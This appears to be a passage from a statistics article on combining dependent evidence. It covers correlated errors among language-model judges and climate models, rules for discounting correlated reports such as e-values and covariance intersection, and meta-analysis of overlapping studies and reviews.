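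This adjustment can explain away any correlation if it is taken far enough. With m models, there are 2ᵐ possible patterns of right and wrong answers to an item. A baseline that sorts items into 2ᵐ types, one for each pattern, leaves no correlation unexplained. Jo and colleagues conclude that measuring this kind of dependence is inherently subjective, and they advise researchers to justify their baseline in advance, try several, and explain any differences between the results.

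For weighing evidence, the choice of whether to remove the effect of difficulty depends on what the person receiving the reports will know. Someone who cannot tell whether a new question is hard should use the correlation of 0.19 in the example, because the question may be hard and agreement on hard questions is less reliable. Someone who knows how hard the question is can treat the two models as independent. A researcher investigating whether the models learned the same mistakes from the same data should also remove the effect of difficulty, but has the problem of measuring difficulty separately from those mistakes.

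Kohli's study partly addresses that problem because it measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so mistakes that only the models share can't be counted as difficulty. With three levels of difficulty, difficulty explained 7% of the shortfall in accuracy on the first test. With ten levels, it explained 13.5% on that test and at most about a third on any test. Some questions may still be hard for models in ways that human disagreement does not capture.

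### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists can compare their models with past observations, but not with the future climate they are trying to predict. Some of the models are also known to be related, because research centres borrow code from one another and some contribute several versions of the same model to the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which collects simulations from around the world.

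Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 climate models with observations from 1979 to 1999. They mapped each model's errors for 35 quantities, such as rainfall and air temperature, and measured how similar the maps were. Using the participation ratio, they found three to four effective models. After they removed the average error the models shared, the number rose to 7.5, and a second method gave 9. Leaving out six models that were closely related to others in the group changed the result by less than 10%, so obvious relationships between models explained little of the similarity.

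Even the lower figure may overstate how many independent models would be as accurate, when averaged, as these 24. If every pair of the 24 models had an error correlation of 0.5, the participation ratio would be 3.6, but their average would be only as accurate as the average of 1.9 independent models.

Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, object to counting the models as effectively eight independent ones. If eight independent estimates were scattered evenly around the truth, they would all be too high or all too low only once in 128 cases. The range of the models' estimates of climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide), 2.1°C to 4.4°C, would therefore contain the true value with 99% confidence. Annan and Hargreaves find this unrealistic given the limitations that all the models share. Their objection is sound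 when the number is used this way, but the figure of about eight describes the models after their average error is removed, and that is the error most likely to put the truth outside the range.

One proposed definition of independence does not require knowing the truth. Two models are independent for a particular researcher if, given what the whole group's outputs look like, learning one model's output would not help that researcher predict the other's. In a test with 25 simulations, knowing the output of another model from the same centre roughly doubled the probability of picking out a model's output, from 0.04 to 0.09. The best prediction lay about 40% of the way from the group's average to the output of that other model.

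This leads to a simple weight. Let α be that fraction, and give the two related models the same weight w. Together they are expected to pull the average as strongly as one model with weight w(1 + α). For the pair to count as one model, this must equal 1, so

w = 1/(1 + α)

If two sources are exact copies, α = 1 and each gets a weight of 0.5. If α = 0.4, each gets about 0.7. This weighting keeps a large family of similar sources from dominating the average, but it cannot correct an error common to every family because it doesn't use observations.

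Other schemes reduce the weight of any models with similar outputs. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) explains that some measure similarity from simulations of the past and others from projections of the future. Annan and Hargreaves argue against penalizing similarity that nobody had reason to expect. They found two models with unusually similar temperatures but no obvious relationship, and such models may be alike because both are close to the truth.

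Tracing the code avoids this problem. *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2023) identified 12 main families of climate models and developed ways to weight models by family or by shared code. According to a summary by PCIC, a Canadian climate research group, models that share code tend to have similar climate sensitivities and therefore to project similar temperatures. Weighting by family gives a lower climate sensitivity than a plain average and removes part of the difference between CMIP5 and CMIP6, two successive rounds of the project. Some of that difference therefore came from which families contributed the most models.

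Ancestry records are not always available, and even complete ones would not determine how much a shared component should count. Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson (2026), in *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*, suggest that separate weights for independence may be unnecessary. They score whole weighted averages against observations, rather than individual models, and find which combinations of weights perform well. If two models are identical, moving weight from one to the other does not change the average, so the observations constrain only their total weight.

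This method still needs a prior distribution over the weights, and a duplicate model can affect that prior. If we add a copy of one model to a set of two, a prior that treats all three alike gives the identical pair two thirds of the weight, on average, before any data come in. Informative observations can correct this, but weak ones may not. Grusdt and colleagues also warn that averaging tends to make the remaining uncertainty look too small.

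### Applying an estimate to new cases

An estimated correlation is most useful when the same sources judge similar cases whose answers are still unknown. Kohli's figures could help someone judge how far to trust those nine models on more sentence pairs from the same collection. The figures are less reliable for a different panel, because correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and the confidence intervals do not account for the choice of models. Newer models may also be more or less correlated than these nine.

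Changing the task adds more uncertainty. The effective number stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 across Kohli's four tests, which is some reason to expect a similar result on other multiple-choice judgements. Kohli cautions that the result might not hold for open-ended writing or code review. The accuracy of a unanimous verdict is even less likely to carry over to other tasks, since it depends on how hard the items are, and Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed.

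For climate projections, the cases available for testing differ more fundamentally from the cases of interest. Pennell and Reichler acknowledge that how well a model simulates the average climate may have little to do with how well it simulates trends. Testing models against one another does not solve this problem. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) describes a fast statistical imitation of climate models, which its developers tested by withholding the future projections of one model family at a time. They note that this measures how well the system predicts an unfamiliar family of models, not how well it would predict the real world. The test would not detect an error common to all the families.

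A correlation measured among sources of one kind also cannot be assumed to hold for another kind. Language models answering the same question err together for different reasons than research teams publishing separate studies, including studies of those models. The warning that different names and different developers are weak evidence of independence still applies. Someone with no cases to check can use published correlations to choose a plausible range, then test whether the conclusion holds at the high end.

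## Discounting evidence when the dependence is only partly known

A reader of several studies may know a plausible range for their correlation, know which dataset they share, or know nothing about how they are related. Different discounting rules suit these situations, and rules that assume less usually give agreement less credit. The five-study example shows the size of this difference when each positive report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the prior is 0.2.

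### Modelling the shared part

A full joint model demands the most knowledge, because it gives a probability to every combination of reports. It often includes a shared term, such as a bias or fault that affects every source. Let s stand for the possible states of that term. If the reports are independent once we know both s and whether the hypothesis is true, then

P(E₁, …, Eₖ | H) = sum over s of P(s | H) × P(E₁ | s, H) × … × P(Eₖ | s, H)

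and the same holds with not-H in place of H. For numerical estimates, s is the size of a bias common to all of them, and an integral replaces the sum.

The same formula can account for uncertainty about the dependence. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the five studies are independent and a 10% chance that they are all copies of one study. The probability of five positive reports is 0.9 × 0.8⁵ + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.375 if the hypothesis is true and 0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0203 if it is false. The joint likelihood ratio is therefore 18.5.

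A weighted average of the two possible ratios, 1,024 and 4, would give 922, which overstates the evidence. If the hypothesis is false, independent studies will almost never all be positive, so nearly all the risk of false agreement comes from the chance that the studies are copies. Even a 1% chance of copies lowers the joint ratio from 1,024 to about 143.

Bayes' rule fully justifies this method if the model is right. But Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981), which develops a joint model for normal distributions, finds that the result is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence.

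Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, applied a joint model to real experts' estimates using a copula, a function that links separate probability distributions into a joint one. In one panel, eight experts estimated 23 quantities whose true values were known. All eight central estimates were too low for eight of the quantities. If the experts had been independent but had the same individual tendencies, the expected number would have been less than one. The average correlation was 0.55.

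Allowing for this correlation did not produce good forecasts. On a calibration scale from 0 to 1, the copula model scored 0.0001, while weighting the experts equally scored 0.15. In a second panel, of property investment managers, the scores were 0.02 and 0.12. Kallen and Cooke point out that the model assumes the same correlation for every pair of experts. It also did not correct for the first panel's tendency to guess low, so it made a narrow forecast around estimates that were often too low.

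### Counting shared evidence once

Sometimes we can separate what the sources have in common from what each one adds. Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) studies experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. Suppose that k experts share evidence C, that expert i also has private evidence Uᵢ, and that all these pieces are conditionally independent given the hypothesis. Expert i's likelihood ratio is then LR(C) × LR(Uᵢ). Multiplying the experts' ratios counts C k times instead of once, so we divide by the extra copies:

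joint likelihood ratio = (LR₁ × … × LRₖ) / LR(C)^(k − 1)

If the five studies share data with a likelihood ratio of 2, each must also have private data with a ratio of 2. The joint ratio is 2 for the shared data multiplied by 2⁵ for the private data, which equals 1,024/2⁴ = 64.

Access to the underlying measurements can make the combined estimate more precise. Suppose each of five estimates is the average of two equally precise measurements, one shared by all five studies and one unique to that study. The errors then have a correlation of 0.5, and the average of the five estimates is worth only 1.67 independent studies because it gives the shared measurement half of the total weight. Someone with the original data could weight all six measurements equally, and the result would be worth three independent studies.

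### Raising the product to a power

When we know only the approximate correlation, we can multiply the likelihood ratios and shrink the result. If n is the effective number of sources,

joint likelihood ratio ≈ (LR₁ × … × LRₖ)^(n/k)

With a correlation of 0.5, the exponent for five studies is 1/3, which gives the joint ratio of about 10 found earlier. Each positive report in effect multiplies the odds by 1.59 instead of 4.

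The rule is exact for normal signals with equal variances and correlations, but it can be a poor approximation for yes-or-no reports. Its main advantage is that it makes a range of correlations easy to test. If the correlation could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.8, the joint ratio falls from 32 to 5.2 across that range, and the probability of the hypothesis falls from 0.89 to 0.57.

### Covariance intersection

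Engineers who combine sensor readings often have no usable estimate of the correlation. Vehicles in a network may exchange estimates of a pedestrian's position, for example, and one vehicle can receive its own data back as part of another's estimate. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a method for such cases called covariance intersection. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with error variances V₁ and V₂, it uses a weight w between 0 and 1:

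1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

x = V × [w x₁/V₁ + (1 − w) x₂/V₂]

Here x is the combined estimate and V is the variance the user reports for it. Users usually choose the w that makes V smallest. The formulas for independent estimates are the same but without the factors w and 1 − w.

Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) explain in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* that the true error variance never exceeds V, whatever the correlation, as long as V₁ and V₂ are no smaller than the true error variances of the two sources. For a single quantity, the combined error varies most when the two errors always rise and fall together, so its standard deviation is at most V × [w/√V₁ + (1 − w)/√V₂]. Since the square of a weighted average never exceeds the weighted average of the squares, the variance is at most V² × [w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂], which equals V² × 1/V, or V.

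This safety reduces the precision of the combined estimate. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Covariance intersection leaves the combined variance at 1, although it would be 0.5 if the estimates were independent. If the variances are 1 and 4, the best choice of w ignores the noisier estimate. The method also treats five equally accurate studies of one quantity as a single study, so the likelihood ratio stays at 4 if their signals match.

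The method does better when the estimates have different strengths. Suppose one camera locates a pedestrian with a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and another camera has these variances reversed. With w at one half, the combined estimate has a variance of 1.6 in each direction, so the total variance falls from 5 for either camera alone to 3.2. If the cameras were independent, the combined variance would be 0.8 in each direction.

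Covariance intersection is cautious because it protects against the least helpful correlation. *State Estimation* (2026) attributes this caution to treating all sources as totally correlated, which is not quite right, because a strong correlation can be helpful. With the two thermometers in the sun, it made the noisier reading useful for correcting the other.

### Averaging e-values

An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In the running example, the null hypothesis is that the claim the five studies support is false. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, interpret an e-value as the amount a bettor receives after staking one unit against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, and the probability of an e-value of c or more is at most 1/c. Rejecting the null hypothesis only when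 the e-value is at least 20 therefore keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%.

Likelihood ratios are e-values when the error rates used to calculate them are correct. If the claim is false, a study in the example has a 20% chance of giving a positive report, with a ratio of 4, and an 80% chance of giving a negative report, with a ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The expected value of the ratio is then 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.

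The average of several e-values is an e-value however the sources depend on one another. This is because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. In betting terms, averaging divides the stake among several bets. Multiplying reinvests all the winnings in the next bet, which is safe only if that bet is still fair given the earlier results. If the five studies are copies and the claim is false, the product of their e-values is 1,024 one time in five, and its expected value is about 205.

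Vovk and Wang also prove that averaging is essentially the best rule that treats all sources alike and is valid under any dependence. Whenever another such rule gives a result above 1, the average is at least as large. For example, a rule that combined five e-values of 4 into 5 would not be valid. Suppose five sources always agree, all giving 4 with probability one quarter and 0 otherwise. Each source gives a valid e-value because its expected value is 1, but the combined value would have an expected value of at least 5/4, which exceeds the limit of 1.

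According to *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025), Wang extended the result to rules that can treat sources differently. Weighted averages, which may include the constant 1, are the only valid rules that no other valid rule improves on. The weights must not depend on the results. Clerico has since given a simpler proof of Wang's result.

Multiplying e-values is valid even without complete independence if each has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, *given the earlier ones*. A laboratory can therefore read earlier results and design its study in response, as long as its new test is valid given those results. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) shows that multiplication is also valid under suitable negative dependence, which keeps the expected product at or below 1. Recurring positive dependence can be very harmful. If the expected product is 1.1 in each round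 of testing and the rounds are independent, the expected product over 50 rounds is about 117.

### Two releases from one telescope survey

A recent application uses data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies to measure how the universe has expanded. DESI's second data release adds new observations to those from the first, which were reprocessed. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (Kim, Mota and Tamosiunas, 2026) tested the standard assumption that the density of dark energy stays constant. The e-value against this assumption was 1.05 in the first release and 33.97 in the second. The second e-value passes the threshold of 20, but the average of the two, 17.51, does not.

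Combining the releases exactly, counting each observation once, would require the covariance between them, which DESI has not published. Without a model of that covariance, the combined value could be anything from zero upwards. One model gives a worst case of 64.7, another gives a range of 28.9 to 33.7, and a third gives a worst case of 16.2. The average can be calculated without any of these models.

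Averaging does need each e-value to be correct, and this assumption can matter more than the dependence. Changing the fixed background values in the cosmological calculation moved the second release's e-value between 8.7 and 1,417. Kim and his co-authors also chose equal weights after the second release was public. To avoid this problem in future, they have fixed weights of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 for the first three releases.

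A p-value doubled to allow for two releases is valid however the releases are related, as an e-value is, and here it gives a much stronger bound. The e-value of 33.97 limits the probability of such a strong result under the null hypothesis to about 3%, but simulations put that probability at about 0.02%. Doubling the simulated figure gives a p-value of about 0.00045.

### The five studies under each method

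| Method | What it assumes about the five studies | Combined factor | Probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the ratios | They are conditionally independent | 1,024 | 0.996 |
| Count shared evidence once | They share data with a ratio of 2 | 64 | 0.94 |
| Joint model with possible copies | There is a 10% chance that all are copies | 18.5 | 0.82 |
| Raise the product to a power | They are normal signals with a correlation of 0.5 | 10 | 0.72 |
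| Covariance intersection | They are normal signals with any correlation | 4 | 0.50 |
| Average the e-values | Nothing about the dependence | 4 | – |
| Joint model with a shared fault | There is a 10% chance of a fault that makes every report positive | 3.9 | 0.50 |

The factors of 4, 4 and 3.9 are close but have different meanings. The 4 from covariance intersection is a lower limit on the support. If five normal signals have the same value and variance, and their covariances do not depend on the hypothesis, no pattern of correlation can make their joint likelihood ratio less than 4.

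If the hypothesis is false, the average e-value is guaranteed to reach 4 at most a quarter of the time. This guarantee does not limit how weak the evidence can be. Each study misses a true hypothesis one time in five, so it could be that whenever the hypothesis is true, exactly one of the five studies misses it. Five positive reports would then prove the hypothesis false. The table therefore gives no probability for the average.

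The 3.9 is the actual likelihood ratio under the earlier shared-fault model. In that model, a single positive report has a ratio of only 2.9, because the possible fault also makes each study less reliable by itself. Averaging protects against unknown dependence but doesn't correct for overrating every source, as happens here, where the average e-value should be 2.9 instead of 4.

### What each mistake costs

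Suppose a reader accepts the hypothesis only if the combined e-value reaches 20. If the hypothesis is true and the studies are independent, the product reaches 20 when at least four of the five are positive, which happens 74% of the time. The average can never exceed 4, so a reader who uses it will never accept the hypothesis, no matter how many such studies there are. But if the hypothesis is false and the studies are copies, the product reaches 20 in 20% of cases, four times the intended maximum of 5%.

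Cautiously averaging e-values instead of multiplying them can lose a lot of evidence, even with two sources. In an example from *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), two laboratories obtain e-values of 7.3 and 8.7. Their product is about 63.5, which is above 20, but their average is 8.

*On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* warns that ignoring correlation can also make forecasts far too confident. If five equally accurate forecasts have an error correlation of 0.5, their average has three times the variance it would have if they were independent. A 95% interval that assumes independence will contain the true value only about 74% of the time. Before the 2016 US presidential election, which Donald Trump won, the forecaster Nate Silver calculated that treating polling errors in different states as independent would reduce Trump's estimated chance of winning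 to 0.2%.

Knowing even a little about the dependence can let us keep much of the evidence that a cautious discount would discard. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) describes averaging for several analyses of the same data and multiplying for independent studies. If three of the five studies share a dataset and the other two are independent of them and of each other, we can combine these methods by averaging the three and then multiplying by the other two. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which is valid however the three overlapping studies are related.

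### Combining forecasts when the correlation is unknown

Economists have studied how people should combine forecasts, or might be expected to, when they do not know the correlation. Levy and Razin, in *Combining Forecasts in the Presence of Ambiguity over Correlation Structures*, consider decision makers who understand each forecast separately and put a limit on the dependence between them. The limit is a number a. With a single hypothesis, it means that every association factor must lie between 1/a and a. Levy and Razin prove that the possible posterior odds then run from

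(odds under independence) / a² to (odds under independence) × a²

In the five-study example, a limit of 2 gives a combined factor between 256 and 4,096. This range is narrow because the limit rules out strong dependence. If the hypothesis is false, five copies of one study are 625 times as likely to all be positive as five independent studies. To allow for studies that are nearly copies, the limit a would have to be about 625 or more, and the combined factor could then range from about 0.003 to 400 million.

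A fixed limit also has less effect as forecasts accumulate. Suppose an investment starts with a 50% chance of success, each investor's own information raises this to 60%, and a is 3. An investor who assumes the worst possible correlation puts the chance at 20% after combining two such forecasts, but 87% after combining ten. Levy and Razin use this result to explain how analysts rating bundles of mortgages could consider many correlation scenarios and still behave as if they had ignored correlation. The result is also a reason to distrust a fixed limit, because the a needed to allow for copies of the example studies grows fivefold with each additional study.

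Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, assume even less knowledge. Their decision maker sees only the experts' final probabilities and knows neither the prior nor how the experts' information is related. They measure a rule for combining these probabilities by its regret, which is the most that its expected squared error can exceed that of someone who knows all the experts' information and how it was generated.

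With no restriction on the dependence between two experts, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.25, which is what always forecasting 50% achieves. If one expert is known to have all the other's information, the lowest regret a rule can guarantee falls to about 0.0225, even when nobody knows which expert it is. The rule that achieves this gives more weight to forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, so it combines forecasts of 60% and 90% into about 82%.

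For two conditionally independent experts, Arieli and colleagues achieve a regret of 0.0260 by using the average forecast as a guess at the prior. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) reduces this to just under 0.0226 with a rule that adds weighted log odds. Weighting log odds resembles raising likelihood ratios to a power, but here the weights compensate for the unknown prior instead of for dependence. With unrestricted dependence, the best guaranteed regret is still 0.25.

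Adding experts does not solve the problem of the unknown prior. Arieli and colleagues prove that, even if the experts are conditionally independent and equally well informed, the best guaranteed regret approaches 0.25 as their number grows. To see how this can happen in the five-study example, suppose five experts start with a probability of 20% and each sees a different positive study. All five will report 50%, and if the studies are independent, the correct combined probability is 99.6%. If the experts had started at 80% and each had seen a negative study, they would also all report 50%, but the correct combined probability would be 0.4%. Someone who knew the shared prior, or received the experts' likelihood ratios instead of their final probabilities, could tell the two cases apart.

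## Meta-analysis of overlapping studies

Researchers who pool published studies often know more about dependence than someone combining forecasts, because papers report sample sizes and often say where the participants came from. A meta-analysis first turns each result into an effect size, a number on a common scale. For a treatment trial, this is often the standardized mean difference, the gap between the treated and control groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The simplest pooled estimate is an average in which each effect size has weight 1/v, where v is its sampling variance. If the effect sizes are independent, the variance of the pooled estimate is 1 divided by the sum of the weights, and its standard error is the square root of that variance.

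Dependence makes this standard error too small. A second effect size from the same people adds its full weight to the sum, as if the researchers had recruited new participants.

### Where the dependence comes from

In the talk *Meta-regression with Dependent Effect Size Estimates*, Hedges (2010) writes each estimate as T = θ + ε, where θ is the true effect in that study and ε is the sampling error. Dependence can enter through either term.

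Viechtbauer (2021) explains that the sampling errors of two estimates become correlated when at least one person contributes data to both. This can happen when a trial measures depression and anxiety in the same patients or compares two drugs with a single placebo group, or when two papers analyse some of the same people. Two studies from one laboratory with different participants have independent sampling errors, but their true effects may be similar because the laboratory used the same equipment and procedures. Viechtbauer points out that whether true effects are correlated is an empirical question.

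### Two correlations an analyst can calculate

For a shared control group, suppose two treatment groups and one control group each have n people and the same variance σ² within groups. Each group's average then has variance σ²/n. The two estimated effects are

T₁ = (average of group 1) − (average of control)

T₂ = (average of group 2) − (average of control)

Each estimate has variance 2σ²/n. The only thing they share is the control group's average, so their covariance is σ²/n, and their correlation is

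(σ²/n) / (2σ²/n) = 1/2

A larger control group reduces the correlation because its average is more precise. If the control group has four times as many people as each treatment group, the correlation falls to 0.2.

Standardized effects have a slightly higher correlation if they are large and have the same sign, because an error in the shared standard deviation inflates or shrinks both. *Correlations between standardized mean differences* gives a general formula that accounts for this. In an example from *Gleser & Olkin (2009)*, a tutorial for the metafor software, three groups of 30 people yield very large effects of 2.38 and 1.67, with a correlation of 0.62.

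The second calculation covers two studies that estimate the same average from overlapping samples. Let the studies have n₁ and n₂ people, with n_c people in both. Each shared person contributes σ²/(n₁n₂) to the covariance of the two averages, and everyone else contributes nothing. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = [n_c σ²/(n₁n₂)] / [σ²/√(n₁n₂)] = n_c / √(n₁n₂)

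If the studies measure different things, we multiply this by the correlation between the two measurements. In *A correction for sample overlap in genome-wide association studies*, LeBlanc, Zuber and colleagues (2018) derive the same expression for studies that test many genetic variants for links to a trait, assuming the variants have no effect. They simulated two studies of 12,500 people each, with 5,000 in common, so the correlation would be 0.4 if both studies measured the same thing.

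The researchers also tested a method that uses one study's results to guide the search for genetic links in another. In simulations with 100,000 variants and no real links, overlapping samples produced an average of 245 false discoveries. Separate samples produced none, and neither did overlapping samples after the researchers removed the calculated correlation.

### A pooled estimate with and without the correction

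Suppose one trial compares two training courses with a single control group and finds standardized effects of 0.38 and 0.32. A separate trial of a similar course finds an effect of 0.07. Every group has 50 people, so each effect has a variance of about 2/50, or 0.04. The errors in the first two effects have a correlation of 0.5 because they share a control group.

| Analysis | Weights | Pooled effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
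|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all three effects as independent | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.257 | 0.115 | 0.030 to 0.483 |
| Keep the weights, correct the standard error | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.257 | 0.133 | −0.005 to 0.518 |
| Use the best weights for the correlation | 2/7, 2/7, 3/7 | 0.230 | 0.131 | −0.027 to 0.487 |

Ignoring the shared control group makes the effect look statistically significant when it is not. It also gives too much weight to the first trial, which raises the estimate.

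Overlap can do much more damage in large databases. *A resource of "bottom-line" variant associations for 1,281 complex traits* reports that pooling published genetic studies without correcting for overlap produced 270,492 associations, 82.7% of which had not appeared in any single published study. Only 27% of the associations replicated in studies the researchers had held out as a check. Removing the overlapping studies was impractical because it was often unclear from the papers whether a smaller study was part of a larger one.

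### Three-level models

Most analysts have historically kept one effect size per study, by averaging or by choosing one, while others have ignored the dependence between effect sizes, according to *Assessing meta-regression methods for examining moderator relationships with dependent effect sizes* (López-López, Van den Noortgate and colleagues, 2017). Keeping one effect discards information, particularly about differences between outcomes. A full multivariate analysis would use every correlation, but Hedges notes that these are almost always unknown.

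A three-level model, described by Van den Noortgate and colleagues (2013) in *Three-level meta-analysis of dependent effect sizes*, estimates part of the dependence from the effect sizes themselves. Without any predictors, effect i in study c is

T_ic = γ + l_c + h_ic + e_ic

Here γ is the overall average effect, l_c is how far study c's average differs from it, h_ic is how far this outcome differs from the study's average, and e_ic is the sampling error. The analyst takes the variance of e_ic from the published results. Software then estimates the variances of l_c and h_ic as the values that make the observed effects most probable, and uses all three variances to weight the effects and calculate the standard error.

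Effects from the same study share l_c, so each extra outcome from a study adds less information than the last. Suppose the variances of l_c, h_ic and e_ic are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.04. One outcome estimates γ with a variance of 0.08. The average of ten outcomes from one study has a variance of 0.03 + 0.05/10 = 0.035, while the average of ten outcomes from ten different studies has a variance of 0.08/10 = 0.008.

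The usual three-level model treats sampling errors as independent even within a study. When the outcomes come from the same people, the estimated variance of the study-level random effect l_c also includes some of the sampling error that the outcomes share. The standard error may still be about right, but the analyst can't treat that variance as a measure of how much true effects differ between studies.

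### Robust variance estimation

Hedges, Tipton and Johnson (2010), in *Robust variance estimation in meta-regression with dependent effect size estimates*, introduced a method that does not require knowing the correlations. The analyst chooses weights, calculates the pooled estimate and subtracts it from each effect size to get a residual. The next step is to multiply each residual by its weight and add up the results *within* each study. The variance of the pooled estimate is then

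robust variance = (sum over studies of each study's total²) / (sum of all weights)²

The robust variance captures dependence by adding the residuals within each study before squaring. If a study reports two identical effects with equal weights and residual e, its total is 2e and its square is 4e². Squaring the residuals separately and then adding them would give 2e². If every study is like this, the robust variance is twice as large as it would be for independent effects, so each study effectively counts once.

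One study's residuals give a very poor estimate of its correlations. The method works because the errors average out over many studies. With few studies it can fail badly, as it does for the two training trials. With equal weights, the residuals sum to 0.187 in one trial and −0.187 in the other, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.088, which is smaller than the 0.115 we got by ignoring the dependence. If all the effects came from one study, the weighted residuals would always sum to zero, and so the standard error would be zero.

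Part of the problem is that each study pulls the pooled estimate towards itself, which makes its residuals too small. For the average of m equally precise studies, the robust variance estimate is on average (m − 1)/m of the true variance, which makes it 20% too low with five studies. The original correction multiplied the estimate by m/(m − p), where p is the number of estimated coefficients. Fisher and Tipton (2015), in *robumeta*, report that this correction is inadequate except in very specific cases.

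Tipton (2015), in *Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression*, developed a better correction in two parts. One enlarges each study's residuals according to how strongly that study influences its own fitted value. The other replaces the usual degrees of freedom, which determine how wide the confidence interval must be, with

degrees of freedom = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

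This has the same form as the participation ratio, but the eigenvalues describe how much information the studies provide about the variance. Fisher and Tipton advise using the correction in every analysis and trusting the result only if the degrees of freedom exceed 4.

The total number of studies can be misleading. Suppose an analyst has 40 equally precise studies and compares the 3 that used a placebo with the 37 that did not. The older rule would give 38 degrees of freedom, but the corrected figure is about 2.3, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from those 3 studies.

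### A combined working model

Robust standard errors are valid for any reasonable weights if there are enough studies, but good weights make the estimate more precise. The original method offered weights for two kinds of dependence, correlated sampling errors and similar true effects. *Meta-analysis with Robust Variance Estimation* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2021) combines the two in a "correlated and hierarchical effects" model. It extends the three-level model by giving sampling errors from the same study a correlation ρ, which the analyst usually has to guess.

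The analyst first chooses a model that fits the way the studies collected their data, preferably before seeing any results. The analyst then estimates the effects as if that model were true, and finally calculates robust standard errors in case it is wrong.

Pustejovsky and Tipton applied this to 117 trials of brief alcohol interventions for young people. The trials reported 1,198 effect sizes, 108 of them from a single trial. Assuming ρ = 0.6, the combined model gave standard errors for the average effect on each type of outcome that were 14% to 43% smaller than the older method's, mostly because of better weights. The assumed ρ made little difference to the average effects but substantially changed the estimates of how much true effects varied, especially when ρ was above 0.8.

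*Meta-Analysis Without Normality* (2026) deliberately uses a simple model of dependence. It lets true effects follow almost any distribution, treats the effect sizes as independent when fitting that distribution, and then corrects the standard errors for dependence within studies. As a result, it cannot separate variation between studies from variation within them.

### Performance with few studies

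López-López and colleagues simulated meta-analyses of 5 to 80 studies, with an average of two, four or eight effects per study, and tested whether a study characteristic predicted effect size. When the characteristic had no real influence, the tests should have produced false positives 5% of the time. Tests that ignored the dependence between effects from the same study produced them more than 20% of the time in most conditions. Three-level models also produced too many unless there were at least 20 studies. Robust variance estimation with a small-sample correction of the kind Tipton recommends kept the rate close to 5%, and with an alternative correction the rate was usually nearer 3%.

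The drawback was much wider confidence intervals. With fewer than 40 studies, the robust intervals were on average far more than 0.4 wide, so they would usually include zero even when the true coefficient was 0.2. With five studies, the more conservative correction gave an average width of 8.7. These intervals accurately reflect the uncertainty, but a meta-analysis of five studies can seldom show what makes their results differ.

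In Pustejovsky and Tipton's simulations of 30 or 60 studies, robust confidence intervals had close to 95% coverage or better, even when the working model was badly wrong. The combined model reduced the typical error by 10% to 50% for predictors that varied within studies, but made little difference for those that varied only between studies. They based the simulations on the alcohol data, and they caution that the methods need more testing where a few studies supply most of the effects.

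These methods also require the analyst to group the effects correctly. Pustejovsky and Tipton assume that effects from different studies have uncorrelated errors. If three papers analyse the same dataset, treating them as three studies leaves their dependence uncorrected. The analyst can put them in one group, but this leaves fewer groups, and robust standard errors require many groups. For a few overlapping papers, calculating the correlation from the shared sample is usually better.

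### Overlap between reviews

The same problem arises when researchers combine several systematic reviews of one question. *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews* explains that a study included in several reviews counts several times, which narrows the confidence interval without adding evidence.

The usual measure of this overlap is the corrected covered area. Let r be the number of different studies, c the number of reviews, and N the total number of times a study appears in a review. Then

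corrected covered area = (N − r) / (rc − r)

The corrected covered area divides the number of repeat appearances of studies by the number there would be if every review included every study. *Barriers and facilitators to the implementation and adoption*, an overview of research on computerised aids for clinical decisions, covers 30 reviews, in which 721 different studies appear 847 times. Its corrected covered area is 126/20,909, or 0.6%. *Effectiveness of lasers in managing dentine hypersensitivity* uses a scale from Pieper and colleagues, on which up to 5% is slight overlap and more than 15% is very high.

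A low corrected covered area can be falsely reassuring when there are many reviews. If each study appeared in exactly two of 30 reviews, the corrected covered area would be 1/29, or 3.4%. This counts as slight overlap, but an analyst who pooled the reviews would count every study twice. *Interventions to reduce cognitive decline post-stroke* reports an overall figure of 0.87% for 69 reviews, but 102 pairs of those reviews had very high overlap. The paper concludes that overlap poses a limited risk of bias, which is too optimistic if its conclusion on any particular treatment rests on those pairs.

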